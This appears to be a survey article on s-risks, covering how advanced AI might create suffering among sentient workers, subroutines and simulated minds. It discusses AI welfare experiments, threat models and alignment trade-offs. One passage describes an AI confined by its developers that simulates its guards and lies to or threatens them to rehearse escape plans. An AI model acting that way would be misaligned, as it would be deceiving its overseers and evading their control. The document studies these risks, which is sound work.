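# Instrumental suffering: how advanced AI might create suffering as a means to its goals

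## What instrumental suffering is and why an indifferent AI might cause it

Instrumental suffering is suffering that an agent creates or accepts because doing so serves some other goal. For example, a farmer may crowd hens into cages to produce eggs cheaply, without wanting the hens to suffer. Since about 2011, a small group of writers has asked whether advanced artificial intelligence could repeat this pattern on a much larger scale. The essayist Brian Tomasik raised the possibility early, and researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which began as the Foundational Research Institute, developed it from 2016 onwards. They consider an AI whose goal has nothing to do with suffering, such as manufacturing some object or advancing science, but which finds it useful to employ sentient minds, meaning minds that can have experiences, including good or bad ones. Those minds might be its workers,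 the inhabitants of its simulations, or hostages in its disputes with other agents.

Nobody has observed anything of this kind on such a scale. The case for worrying about it rests on argument and analogies with evolution, slavery and farming, and its proponents are fairly open about that. In *A typology of s-risks* (2018), Tobias Baumann describes his scenarios as informed guesses and warns that together they may cover only a small part of the danger.

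### S-risks and the place of instrumental suffering among them

Researchers call the outcome they fear an s-risk, short for suffering risk, and have defined the term in two ways. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, 2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines s-risks as events that would bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to the expected future suffering that anyone's actions can affect. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) instead refers to "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly more than everything Earth has seen so far. If we already expect the future to contain a trillion times Earth's past suffering, an event that would add a thousand times Earth's past suffering meets the second definition but arguably not the first.

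Later writers mostly keep the fixed yardstick. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, quotes a nearly identical definition and adds that futures with both good and bad in them also qualify if they contain vast amounts of severe suffering. An s-risk therefore need not involve extinction, or even a future that is bad on balance. In Althaus and Gloor's example, a future with 10³⁵ happy beings also contains 10²⁵ unhappy ones. This counts as an s-risk even though humanity has neither died out nor lost its potential. The threshold is still high enough that, by Baumann's estimate, factory farming falls several orders of magnitude short despite the number of animals involved.

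The word "instrumental" comes from the distinction between terminal goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants only because they help it get something else, as most people want money. DiGiovanni applies this distinction to AI in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, explaining that a system would be willing to bring about an s-risk if large amounts of suffering were useful for its goals, even if it didn't want suffering for its own sake.

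Baumann sorts s-risks by how they arise. An incidental s-risk is a by-product of an efficient way to reach a goal. The agent either does not care about the suffering or would rather avoid it but will not make the sacrifice needed. In an agential s-risk, an agent causes harm on purpose, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or as a threat in an escalating conflict. A natural s-risk is not caused by a powerful agent. An example would be wild animals suffering on many planets.

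Instrumental suffering falls into more than one category of Baumann's typology. The suffering of workers and simulated minds usually counts as incidental, and suffering used in threats as agential. Sadism is also agential, but it is not instrumental. It also helps to ask whether the suffering itself serves the AI's goal or is a side effect of something else that does, a question the typology leaves open.

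| Case | Baumann's type | What the suffering contributes | Would an equally effective painless substitute end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers whose pain steers their behaviour | Incidental | It does the work | Yes, if some other signal steers them as well |
| Workers who suffer as a quirk of their design | Incidental | Nothing | Yes |
| Simulations that supply information | Incidental | Usually nothing; it comes with the accuracy | Yes, if the results stay accurate |
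| Threats | Agential | Its prospect moves the target | Not unless the target fears something else as much |
| Sadism (for contrast) | Agential | It is the goal itself | No |

The last column matters most for prevention. An AI that merely tolerates suffering has no reason to resist a painless design that performs equally well, so engineers could solve the problem by finding one. But an AI that uses suffering to coerce an opponent would lose its leverage without the suffering, which gives it a reason to resist.

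### The argument from indifference

The general argument has four steps.

1. A powerful AI has a goal that it can pursue on a very large scale.
2. Some useful means to that goal involve suffering.
3. The AI gives the suffering too little weight to forgo those means.
4. The AI's resources multiply the result.

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, uses a common example from writing on AI risk, the paperclip maximiser, which is an AI whose only terminal goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He suggests that such an AI might still create suffering even if it wiped out all existing life. An AI intelligent enough to take over the Earth would need robots to run its factories, mines and energy harvesters, and scientists and engineers to design them, and some of these might be sentient. It would also do science, possibly including experiments on sentient creatures.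 Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, makes the general point that the harm from an uncontrolled AI probably comes almost entirely from what it builds to reach its goal, rather than from the thing it optimises for.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains the potential scale of instrumental suffering through convergent subgoals, which are things that help with almost any goal, such as more intelligence, continued existence and more resources. Most resources lie beyond Earth, so most powerful AIs would eventually colonise space unless doing so took too many resources. According to the essay, this holds even for a modest-sounding goal such as protecting the White House, because a maximiser that is 99.99% sure of success will use a galaxy's computing power to reach 99.991%. The essay supports the premise that AIs will be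 maximisers with the example of a chess computer, which looks for the best move and never settles for a good one. The example is weak support because a chess program searches hard within fixed limits on time and hardware and makes no attempt to extend them.

A paperclip maximiser has a reason to limit its workforce and its simulations, because matter used for supercomputers can't become paperclips. Gloor's report contrasts it with a "paperclip protector", which cares only about the safety of a single paperclip. Once the paperclip is secure, the protector has almost no use for a galaxy's resources except defence, research and contingency planning, all of which might involve sentient minds. An AI that cares only about its own reward signal would be in much the same position. If Gloor is right, an unambitious goal could produce more instrumental suffering than an ambitious one, though he concedes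 that protectors may also be easier to bargain with.

An inequality makes the third step more exact. Let b stand for how much better a painful means serves the AI's goal than the best painless alternative, s for the extra suffering, and w for the weight the AI gives to each unit of suffering. The AI picks the painful means when b > w × s. If w is zero, any positive b is enough, which is the reasoning behind Althaus and Gloor's remark that an indifferent AI would create suffering minds for "even the slightest benefit". But when b is negative, because the painless design takes fewer resources, the indifferent AI picks that design just as readily. Indifference removes a reason to avoid suffering, but whether the AI has a reason to cause it depends on how well painless alternatives serve its goal, which the general argument doesn't address.

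The fourth step relies on very large numbers of possible minds. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a trillion of the minds around one such star suffered severely, there would be 10¹³ sufferers, more than a thousand times the present human population. These are estimates of what physics might permit, not forecasts, but they are why writers in this field pay attention to outcomes in which only a small fraction of minds suffer.

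### Three routes to an AI that accepts suffering

Gloor describes several ways an AI could come to discount suffering, three of which are directly relevant to instrumental harm. In the simplest case, attempts to give the AI human values fail and it places no value on avoiding suffering, as with the paperclip maximiser.

An AI might also care only about humans, or only about minds that are similar enough to human ones by some criterion. Its designers might consider it a success, and it would protect people, but it would give no weight to the suffering of a simulated animal or of some small process inside a computer. Current AI governance documents offer a modest parallel. A review from the Center for Reducing Suffering found that they systematically leave out the interests of animals, and that the rare mentions mostly treat animals as a resource or as part of an ecosystem. Policy documents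 are not an AI's values, but they suggest that the people who write the rules do not extend concern beyond humans by default.

In the third case, the AI causes suffering even though it cares about suffering a great deal. Suppose its goal is classical utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest surplus of happiness over suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonising space forgoes 10¹⁴ potential lives. Spending an hour redesigning the colonisation robots so that they cannot suffer would then forgo 3.6 × 10¹⁷ potential lives, so an AI that took the estimate literally would launch the robots without redesigning them. In terms of the inequality, w is substantial, but b is enormous. Gloor thinks that an AI with this goal that was also willing to compromise with people who prioritise reducing suffering could avoid most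 of the instrumental suffering at a tolerable loss, perhaps no more than 15% of the happy simulations it would otherwise run. He gives the percentage as an example and does not derive it.

It is unclear how likely anyone is to build a utilitarian AI. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary hostile to utilitarianism, claims that a large fraction of people in AI development lean towards it. Its evidence is mostly the social ties of a few prominent staff and one researcher's guesses about opinion in the industry.

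### Why alignment may be neither sufficient nor necessary

Alignment means making an AI's goals match what humans intend. Two of the three routes could involve an aligned AI, since the humans-only AI and the utilitarian AI may both be doing what their makers asked. DiGiovanni concludes that alignment does not appear sufficient to prevent s-risks, and gives further reasons. People with ordinary values may not care much about digital minds, and an AI that shared those values might be especially motivated to spread sentient life without considering its welfare. An obedient AI could also serve someone cruel. And training that almost aligns an AI might produce one that pursues suffering as an end in itself, which is a separate problem from instrumental suffering. Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026) argue in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that technical alignment with current social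 values could lock in the blind spots of those values. They list digital suffering, as a by-product or a conflict strategy, among the results.

Alignment also doesn't look strictly necessary for preventing instrumental suffering. A misaligned AI with insentient machinery would be a catastrophe for humanity but would cause no suffering through that machinery. DiGiovanni suggests that preventing s-risks from AI may take only coarse steering of its preferences, a smaller task than full control. Gloor argued similarly in 2016 that a utopian outcome requires the right builders, the right values, a correct specification of those values and probably the right decision theory, whereas a "fail-safe" approach only has to keep the AI away from the worst outcomes.

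Sotala and Gloor recommend general alignment work, arguing that most humans oppose mass suffering and an aligned AI would too. DiGiovanni doubts that such work is robustly positive. Sotala and Gloor seem to be right about the indifferent AI, since even weak human concern for digital minds would lead an aligned AI to give their suffering some weight, and a small weight matters a lot when the amount of suffering is astronomical. But alignment work may achieve nothing in the case of an AI that cares only about humans, because theاvalues it transmits are the cause of the problem.

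### Do many unlikely routes add up?

Each scenario is speculative, and Althaus and Gloor accept that any one of them may be improbable. But they argue that the prediction is disjunctive, meaning it comes true if at least one of the scenarios does. They cite psychological research by Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter, which found that people underestimate the probability of disjunctions and may even rate "A or B" as less likely than A alone.

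Suppose, for illustration, that five routes each have a 3% chance of occurring. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. If they are fully correlated, so that either all five occur or none do, the chance is still 3%.

The true probability lies between those figures, at a point that depends on how much the routes have in common, which is a lot. The worker and simulation routes require that artificial minds can suffer, and most versions of every mechanism need an AI or a group of AIs with command of enormous resources and little concern for its victims. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that these common premises all hold, and that if they do, each route has an independent 30% chance. Each route still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now about 8%, and adding more routes could never raise it above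 10%. The disjunction argument is therefore effective against someone who doubts a particular scenario, but has very little force against someone who doubts that computers can suffer.

DiGiovanni lists two general reasons to think s-risks are very improbable: there is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards something other than suffering. The argument from indifference addresses only the second, because it does not depend on any agent wanting suffering.

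Few probability estimates have been published. In the best known, Tomasik gives about a 70% chance that humans or their descendants, if they colonise space, will cause more suffering than they reduce. He reasons that life on planets captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured much more could run far more minds, and total suffering would rise unless suffering among those minds were extremely rare.

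Tomasik's 70% estimate is a personal judgement with no model behind it. It covers only futures shaped by humans or their descendants, so it does not apply to the paperclip maximiser. As Tomasik stresses, it leaves out happiness and every other positive value. It also sets aside any bargains that people worried about suffering might strike with everyone else. It does not measure severity, so a flourishing galactic civilisation with occasional misery would count towards the 70% as much as a hellish one. Someone could accept the estimate and still be optimistic about the future as a whole. Althaus and Gloor, who take the risk of future suffering seriously, think that expected future happiness exceeds expected future suffering, plausibly by quite a bit, if extremes of each are given equal weight. But they reject the million-to-one ratio that some of their colleagues had suggested to them.

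### Precedents, and the case that efficiency removes suffering

These authors most often cite natural selection as the precedent for an indifferent process causing suffering on a large scale, since it filled the world with animals that starve, fall ill and get eaten. Althaus and Gloor claim only weak support from this, which seems right. Selection could work only by small changes to existing organisms, so pain may be a solution that was within reach rather than the best possible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on prioritising artificial intelligence makes the same point about brains, arguing that AI designers should be able to surpass them because designers can start afresh.

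Slavery and factory farming come closer, because in both, people chose painful means to other ends. Sotala and Gloor quote an estimate that close to 12 million Africans crossed the Atlantic in slave ships. DiGiovanni observes that, corporal punishment aside, slaveholders mostly did not seek the suffering they caused, but permitted it because their victims did not matter morally to them. Farms killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat each year from 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. Most consumers would probably prefer that the animals had not suffered, but are unwilling to pay for the painless option, which fits the second half of Baumann's definition of an incidental s-risk almost exactly.

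Sotala and Gloor report a reply from Ben West, who accepts these cases but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They farm animals intensively because that is the cheapest way to get meat, and if meat from cell cultures became cheaper, they would stop for the same reason. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour. On this view, as technology improves, the efficient solution tends to become the painless one.

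One difference between the precedents and the AI case supports West's argument. Slaveholders and farmers took control of beings that could already suffer, whereas an AI would design its workforce and would have no reason to include a capacity for pain unless that capacity was useful or came with something else that was. But West's optimism also rests on humans' usual willingness to give up some efficiency to avoid cruelty, which an indifferent AI would lack. Among humans, the painless option can win even when it is slightly less efficient. With w at zero, it has to be at least as efficient as the painful one every time, for every task. West concedes that his argument is not decisive, and that the lazy solution may sometimes be the painful one, as with a game world full of sentient characters. DiGiovanni says that an s-risk from digital workers is unlikely by default if it is very easy to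 design minds that do the work with little or no suffering. If it is hard, some agents will not make the effort to design them that way.

One objection is that an indifferent process should create happiness as readily as misery. Althaus and Gloor grant in a footnote that their scenarios have positive counterparts, such as "happy subroutines". Their simpler answer is that anyone who puts even somewhat more weight on preventing suffering than on creating happiness will tend to find the risks larger than the benefits. That is true, but it won't persuade a reader who weighs the two equally. Their other answer appeals to the fragility of value. What humans value is complicated, so fewer arrangements of matter would amount to something we value highly than to strong suffering, and an undirected process is more likely to produce the suffering. They observe that few people would care much about a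 few seconds of intense happiness in a mind with no life before or after it.

This second answer depends on a particular view of what is good. For a hedonist, who holds that pleasant experience is valuable however simple the mind that has it, the two targets could be the same size. Carl Shulman has argued, in a passage Sotala and Gloor summarise, that if pleasure and pain take the same energy to produce, even a weak bias towards benevolence could lead to more happiness than suffering overall. An indifferent AI has no such bias, so for a hedonist the balance would depend on which experiences happen to be useful to it. Even if happiness outweighed suffering, the s-risk would remain under the usual definition, because happy minds elsewhere do not reduce the number of suffering ones.

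## Sentient workers and suffering subroutines

An AI with large plans would have to delegate work to both robots and software. It might launch software agents to manage the robots, and it might divide its own reasoning among many internal processes, any of which might be able to suffer.

### The origin of the term

Brian Tomasik says in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) that he learned from Carl Shulman in 2009 that subroutines might matter ethically. A subroutine is a set of instructions that performs one task within a larger program, such as sorting a list. Tomasik coined "suffering subroutines" in a 2011 post on the forum Felicifia, partly because it paired nicely with "sentient simulations", which are explicit models of organisms, accurate enough to be conscious. A suffering subroutine is an incidental process that may matter morally even though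 nobody set out to model a mind. Artificial creatures are a borderline case, since they would count as sentient simulations in a psychology experiment but as suffering subroutines if they did industrial work.

On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik uses "subroutine" broadly to mean almost any part of a larger system that takes inputs and acts on them, including government departments and football players. But he notes that people who talk about suffering subroutines usually mean components too simple to speak up for themselves.

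### Research teams and the global workspace

In Tomasik's main example, an AI wants to understand physics better and sets aside some of its computing power for string theory. To save time, it creates many research teams that work in parallel and publish their results to one another. The teams compete to produce the best findings and win "grant money", meaning more computing power. When a team makes a small discovery, the good news spreads through the team and encourages it to do more of whatever led to the discovery. Tomasik thinks such teams might be enough like agents to deserve moral concern.

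One could object that the teams all serve the same goal, so the AI could plan their work centrally, without competition. Tomasik replies that evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidates and keep the best, are widely useful and hard to replace. He also doubts that suffering requires competition, relying on global workspace theory, a leading scientific theory of consciousness.

According to global workspace theory, many unconscious processes in the brain work in parallel on sensations and memories. They form coalitions that compete for attention. The brain then broadcasts the winning coalition's information to all the other processes, which use it to update memories, learn and choose actions. A person is conscious of whatever their brain is broadcasting. In LIDA, a computer model based on the theory, this cycle repeats about ten times a second.

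Tomasik points out that many organised systems broadcast information in roughly this way. A stock exchange broadcasts a price, and thousands of trading programs adjust to it. An AI coordinating a large workforce would probably need similar broadcasts at many levels, from the whole enterprise down to the parts of a single worker. If broadcasting is all there is to consciousness, the AI would create conscious minds just by organising itself well.

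It is far from certain that a machine with a workspace would be conscious. Stan Franklin, one of the managers of the LIDA project, considered an earlier version of the system "functionally conscious" but not "phenomenally conscious", meaning that it performed the functions of consciousness without having experiences. Tomasik thinks this distinction is confused, but a footnote to his dialogue cites a conversation with the philosopher David Chalmers, whose summary describes it as "a big leap" to go from a workspace in the brain to the claim that any system with a workspace is conscious. Even if machines with workspaces are conscious, it doesn't follow that they suffer. For example, a research team might broadcast that a calculation had failed without anything feeling bad about it.

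### How far a broad view of consciousness helps

Tomasik's broad view of consciousness makes some suffering subroutines almost inevitable. He thinks that all systems are at least marginally conscious, though the degree matters enormously. In Reducing Suffering's *Which computations do I care about*, he suggests that digital minds deserve care if they run the right algorithms, whatever they are made of. He has also suggested that some present-day robots and other programs that learn from rewards may be marginally sentient.

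But a broader view of what can suffer makes the problem less specific to indifferent AI. Tomasik writes on the website Reducing Suffering that eliminating suffering from simple processes seems impossible without giving up computation altogether. He adds that a utopia of blissful simulated people might contain more suffering subroutines than galaxies full of paperclip factories, because human brains have so many sophisticated parts. He is "very undecided" about whether these processes would deserve a lot of moral weight or only a trivial amount.

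It is also unclear what would be good or bad for such simple processes. In one of Tomasik's examples, twenty programs write to the same region of a disk one after another, each overwriting the last. Nineteen of them are frustrated if each "wants" its own data to stay there, but all twenty are satisfied if each only "wants" some data on the disk. Readers who do not share Tomasik's view would worry only about workers with richer minds, and would need an explanation of why those minds would contain pain.

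### Why a designer might reuse pain

Sotala and Gloor argue that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and that its evolution suggests it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI that built robots or software agents might therefore give them pain if that was the most efficient way to make them behave as it needed.

Edelman (2022), in *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*, explains why feeling pain might be useful in addition to having information about damage. A video-game player can ignore a display showing that their character is badly hurt, but couldn't if the game were connected to their own vital organs. A self-driving car built on the same principle would feel pain when it left its lane. Edelman worries that engineers will be attracted to a motive that the machine can't ignore. He also cites a theory by Kolodny and colleagues, in which processes inside an agent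 bid for control of its behaviour by staking a limited resource, and the agent experiences the loss of that resource as pain. If that is right, Tomasik's research teams, which compete for computing power, have an uncomfortably similar structure.

Sotala and Gloor add a reason to expect more misery than joy. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson has proposed that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive emotions encourage open-ended activities, such as play, that build skills, friendships and other resources. An AI that wanted to keep control of its workers might find specific responses very useful but have little use for workers with their own resources, so its workforce could end up with negative emotions and almost no positive ones.

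This is plausible for a mining robot but less so for a research team, whose job is to explore. Sotala and Gloor accept that the AI would value intellectual resources that helped its workers do their jobs. Fredrickson's hypothesis also describes what emotions do in creatures that already have them, so it doesn't show that a robot needs to feel fear to back away from a cliff.

### Does a penalty have to hurt?

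Reinforcement learning, a standard way to train AI systems, gives a program's actions a numerical score, called a reward, and adjusts the program to score higher in future. A negative reward is a penalty, but the program need not feel anything when it is penalized. In much present-day training, the program never receives the reward as an input. Williams (2026) notes in *Do bots feel bad?* that in one experiment with a language model, the reward was external to the model and changed its internal settings directly.

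The sign of a reward is also partly arbitrary. In a task that never ends, where each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before and γ is between 0 and 1, adding a constant c to every reward raises every strategy's total by c/(1 − γ), so the best strategy stays the same. A designer could give 1 for success and 0 for failure, or 0 for success and −1 for failure, and the ideal behaviour would be identical. Edelman cites simulations in which agents did better with alternating positive and negative states than with positive ones alone. This suggests that negative signals can help learning, but those states were also quantities in a program.

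The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed four conditions that must be met for a penalty to count as suffering. Tomasik thinks they are too narrow and replies to each in the Center on Long-Term Risk dialogue. Edelman asks what a system would lose if an engineer removed one of them to prevent suffering.

| Metzinger's condition | Tomasik's reply | What removing it might cost, according to Edelman |
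|---|---|---|
| The system is conscious | All systems are, at least marginally | Any practical advantages of consciousness |
| It has a sense that the suffering is its own | Pain can be a flood of "badness" that the sufferer doesn't attribute to anyone | The system's grasp of itself as something separate from the world |
| The experience has negative valence, meaning that it is unpleasant | Valence is important, but on a broad reading it includes any information that produces avoidance | The preference for success over failure |
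| The negative valence is "transparent", so the system can't doubt it | Agony is still bad if the sufferer is unsure about it, and simple agents can't doubt anything | Efficiency, because the system would be distracted by its own processing |

In 2020, Edelman and Aman Agarwal proposed a way to avoid these drawbacks. A machine could keep its model of itself but identify with bare awareness rather than with that model, as some Buddhist meditators aim to do. Edelman has since come to doubt this, because a system that treated its mistakes as nobody's fault would probably learn badly from them. He also describes switching the self-model off during routine work and restoring it only for difficult decisions. He concludes that separating consciousness from suffering without losing effectiveness is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Even if he is right, that matters only for workers that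 need to be conscious, and nobody has shown that mining or physics requires consciousness.

### Happy workers and miserable ones

Even if workers had to have feelings, the feelings might be good. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through technology, has proposed "gradients of bliss", in which differences in degree of happiness guide a mind. Tomasik applies this idea to his research teams. A discovery could bring a burst of pleasure or temporary relief from constant discomfort. He calls the second design "gradients of agony". If both designs work about equally well, someone who cares about the workers can choose bliss, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to prefer either.

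Shulman responded to Tomasik's dialogue by noting that there could be "smiling happy subroutines too". Tomasik also concedes that workers would presumably enjoy their tasks. Humans evolved to dislike exertion because it uses energy, but an engineer would build a robot to want to do its job. He thinks more sophisticated workers might still feel mild unpleasantness when they wasted time or energy. This is far milder than the severe suffering that an s-risk requires, although some workers in an enormous workforce might suffer severely if something went wrong.

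If the workers are brain emulations (software copies of human brains), they would inherit the human capacity for pain. Nick Bostrom warns that anxious or unhappy emulations might turn out to be the most productive, and imagines one running on a steep treadmill, whose next break is 49 years away and will also be its death. But the economist Robin Hanson expects emulations to be generally happy, even though they would spend most of their time working. Sotala and Gloor object that Hanson's optimism depends on economic pressure happening to favour happiness. Bostrom's pessimism depends just as much on what makes workers productive, and he offers his scenario only as a possibility.

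### The price of a painless worker

A small difference in cost can determine whether an AI creates suffering. For example, suppose design A costs 100 and causes 40 units of suffering over the worker's life, while design B does the same work for 101 and causes none. An AI that gives suffering no weight picks A to save 1. In the earlier inequality, b is 1 and s is 40, so the AI picks B if w, the weight it gives each unit of suffering, is above 0.025. If B costs 100 or less, A has no advantage at any value of w.

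The AI may also have to invent B. If the research takes F units of resources and the AI needs N workers, B is the better choice when 40w is greater than 1 + F/N. With a trillion workers, F/N is tiny unless the research takes an enormous amount of resources, but running B still takes 1 extra unit per worker. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether painless workers would always take more resources to build or run, which nobody knows. A design with no machinery for pain might well take fewer. With emulations, however, the painful version comes first, and removing the pain without damaging the rest of the mind could be difficult.

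### Evidence from present AI systems

Researchers have begun to test whether language models have anything like valence. They mostly look for functional valence, which Williams defines as a state that plays the same causal role as a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, whether or not the system experiences it.

Some of the studies compare what models report with what they do. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *New experimental paper on LLM welfare*, found notable agreement between the preferences models stated and the choices they made in a virtual environment. Ren, Li, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wellbeing*, had 56 models compare conversations and choose which had made them "more happy / less sad". Across 42 models, these choices correlated with the models' happiness ratings on a seven-point scale at an average of 0.47. Models that could end a conversation tended to leave the ones they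 rated poorly. Williams points out that a model that had learned that certain topics are inappropriate might leave conversations about them, and call those conversations sad, without having any state resembling displeasure.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, studied models' choices instead of relying on self-reports. Each model wrote short passages about two meaningless "zones". The researchers then had it reprocess the text, and during the passages about one zone they added a pattern of internal activity associated with positive or negative feelings. They turned this "steering" off before asking the model to choose a zone. Although the visible text was the same in every condition, five of the seven models tended to favour a positively steered zone and avoid a negatively steered one.

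In a further test on one model, OLMo-2-32B, the researchers steered the model and gave it a tool to remove the steering. It removed strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for steering with random patterns and 4–5% for positive steering. In one transcript, it did so while denying that it had any personal experiences.

This is some of the best evidence for functional valence so far, but it isn't clear whose state the models were acting on. When the passages described a visit by someone called Maya, steering changed the model's own choice by about as much. It also changed the model's predictions about a person who had never visited either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models mainly treated the induced state as a property of the zone, and that their results don't establish that the models experience anything.

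*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) identified a "pain" direction in the internal activity of 25 models that responded more to mistreatment of the model than to the user's suffering. On a standardised scale, it averaged +0.43 when a user mistreated the model, −0.35 in neutral conversations and −0.60 when the user was suffering. Repeated rejection of the model's work, a situation much like that of a losing research team, scored +0.72. However, the researchers took their readings just as the model was about to reply, so the direction could represent the pain of whoever is speaking next.

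When Tagliabue and colleagues strengthened the pain direction in three specially trained models, the models chose harmful buttons, including ones that deleted their own weights, in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% without steering. They pressed the buttons even when doing so offered no relief, so the researchers interpret this more as a breakdown of harm avoidance than as an attempt to escape. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained models on a maze and isolated the internal pattern associated with punished routes. Strengthening it made a model get stuck in loops of self-doubt on unrelated problems. Workers in these states would be of little use to an AI, but the researchers imposed the states artificially, and a worker might work better with a milder signal that it had learned to use.

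Williams concludes that the evidence does not yet establish functional valence. Most of it could also reflect preferences, judgements about value or role-play, and none of the three main studies he reviews tested whether valence biases attention, memory or judgement as it does in animals. Even evidence that did establish functional valence would not settle whether models feel anything.

The studies also provide little evidence about workers that an AI designed from scratch, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain. Tagliabue and colleagues found the pain direction in models that had received only this initial training, and Han and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used an existing representation. If these states ever amounted to suffering, they would have come from human data rather than from a designer who found pain efficient.

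### When making workers safe makes them suffer

Even a worker that enjoys its job has to be made that way, and Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that aligning an AI that merits moral consideration could easily involve mistreating it. Their example is Emma, a brain emulation made by a fictional company called OpenMind. Engineers repeatedly cause her stress, anxiety or fear when she has unaligned thoughts, until she stops having them. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals survive. One stage takes just under two calendar years but about ten million years of Emma's subjective time. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this process plausibly wrongs her, including deception, brainwashing, confinement and the infliction of suffering.

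OpenMind might try to compensate Emma with a great deal of pleasure. Bradley and Saad reply that compensation doesn't generally cancel a wrong, and that pleasure for the finished Emma does nothing for the earlier versions that the company deleted. OpenMind might instead make her a willing servant who endorses everything done to her. But engineers would have to instil those values through the very process that needs justifying, because they can't write them directly into an emulation. Monitoring her brain for signs of pain would help, but during training she would often be in states unlike those of any human, which researchers might not know how to interpret.

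Bradley and Saad don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible. They also stipulate strong evidence that Emma is conscious, which makes hers an easy case in one respect. Their argument is about human developers, but it could also apply to an AI that builds its own workforce. Such an AI would also need workers that reliably pursued its goals, and if it were indifferent to suffering, it would have no moral reason to look for gentler ways to train them.

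## Simulations of sentient minds run for information

An AI with no use for sentient workers might still create sentient minds to learn from them. Nick Bostrom calls harm to sentient minds inside an AI's own computations "mindcrime". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to part of his 2014 book, gives the standard example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them. Mindcrime covers more than suffering. An AI that simulated a contented person and then painlessly deleted them might have committed a kind of murder without adding to an s-risk.

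### From prediction to sentience

Eliezer Yudkowsky had set out the underlying argument in *Nonperson Predicates* in 2008. An AI that deals with people needs to predict them, so it looks for the model that predicts them best. Yudkowsky compares this search to astronomy. Early astronomers described the planets' paths with combinations of circles that bore little resemblance to the real solar system. Later astronomers tracked a simplified Uranus from moment to moment under the law of gravity, and this model was so accurate that they deduced Neptune's existence from the real planet's deviations from it. The most accurate model of a person might likewise track that person's thoughts from moment to moment, including the thoughts that lead people to talk about their own experiences. If asked whether it was conscious, the model would answer yes for much the same reasons as the person.

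Yudkowsky thinks such a model of a person may well be a person itself, though not necessarily the same one. The AI could consider trillions of hypotheses about the people around it and discard each one that failed, and some of these might be people "who die when they are disproven".

A model can also describe pain without producing any. For example, a table might record that 99% of people who touch a hot stove pull their hand away. A more detailed model might pass a signal from a simulated hand through simulated attention, memory and motivation until a simulated arm pulled the hand away. Both models could make the same prediction, but only the second carries out anything like the process that causes pain in humans.

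Whether the second model would suffer depends on a further assumption, substrate independence, which holds that the right computation is enough for experience, whatever hardware runs it. Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003) assumes that "a computer running a suitable program would be conscious", but acknowledges that the thesis is not entirely uncontroversial.

### What an AI might want to find out

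In Sotala and Gloor's version of Bostrom's example, the AI puts simulated people in a variety of situations to study psychology and sociology. The subjects would suffer in any distressing situation. The AI would have little reason to spare them, because its research would include how people behave when frightened or bereaved.

An AI might also want to predict a particular opponent. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) mentions simulations of what humans would do in a conflict. Bradford Saad's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023) suggests that an AI confined by its developers might test escape plans in simulations. The victims could then be simulated copies of its guards, which the AI would lie to or threaten again and again. It would include their fear in the simulation because fear affects whether a guard gives in.

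Planning a war could require far more copies. Tomasik's example is based on Monte Carlo tree search, a method some game-playing programs use to choose moves. The program tries a move from the current position and plays the game forward, often with quick or random moves on both sides, until it gets a result. It records the result for the moves that led to it, then starts again, spending more time on moves that have done well so far. After many rounds, it picks the move with the best record.

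The computer player in the strategy game *Total War: Rome II* uses Monte Carlo tree search, and the actions it simulates are primitive. Tomasik worries that an AI with a real enemy might search through hypothetical wars in a similar way, simulating each in fine detail for accuracy. Every simulation could contain its own soldiers and civilians, or sentient machines if AIs did the fighting. It would include their injuries and panic because these affect who wins. Tomasik expects something better to replace Monte Carlo tree search, but he thinks planning will probably always need some sort of simulation.

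The largest populations might come from simulated evolution. An AI about to expand into space would want to know how likely it was to meet rivals, but it would have only one planet's history as evidence. Sotala and Gloor suggest that it might rerun that history to locate the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever usually stops lifeless matter from developing into a visible civilisation. Tomasik imagines vast numbers of such runs on different kinds of planet. Most of the simulated animals would die in pain soon after birth, as wild animals do. DiGiovanni suggests that the AI might not prevent this because doing so could make the simulation less faithful and would take time and effort.

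Rare events take many runs to measure. Suppose one suitable planet in a million produces a civilisation. To estimate that rate to within about 10%, the AI would need to see roughly 100 civilisations, so it would have to simulate 100 million planets. The amount of suffering would depend on how far life usually develops. If life hardly ever begins, nearly all the runs would contain no life, but if it often gets as far as animals and then stalls, nearly all of them could contain hundreds of millions of years of animal life.

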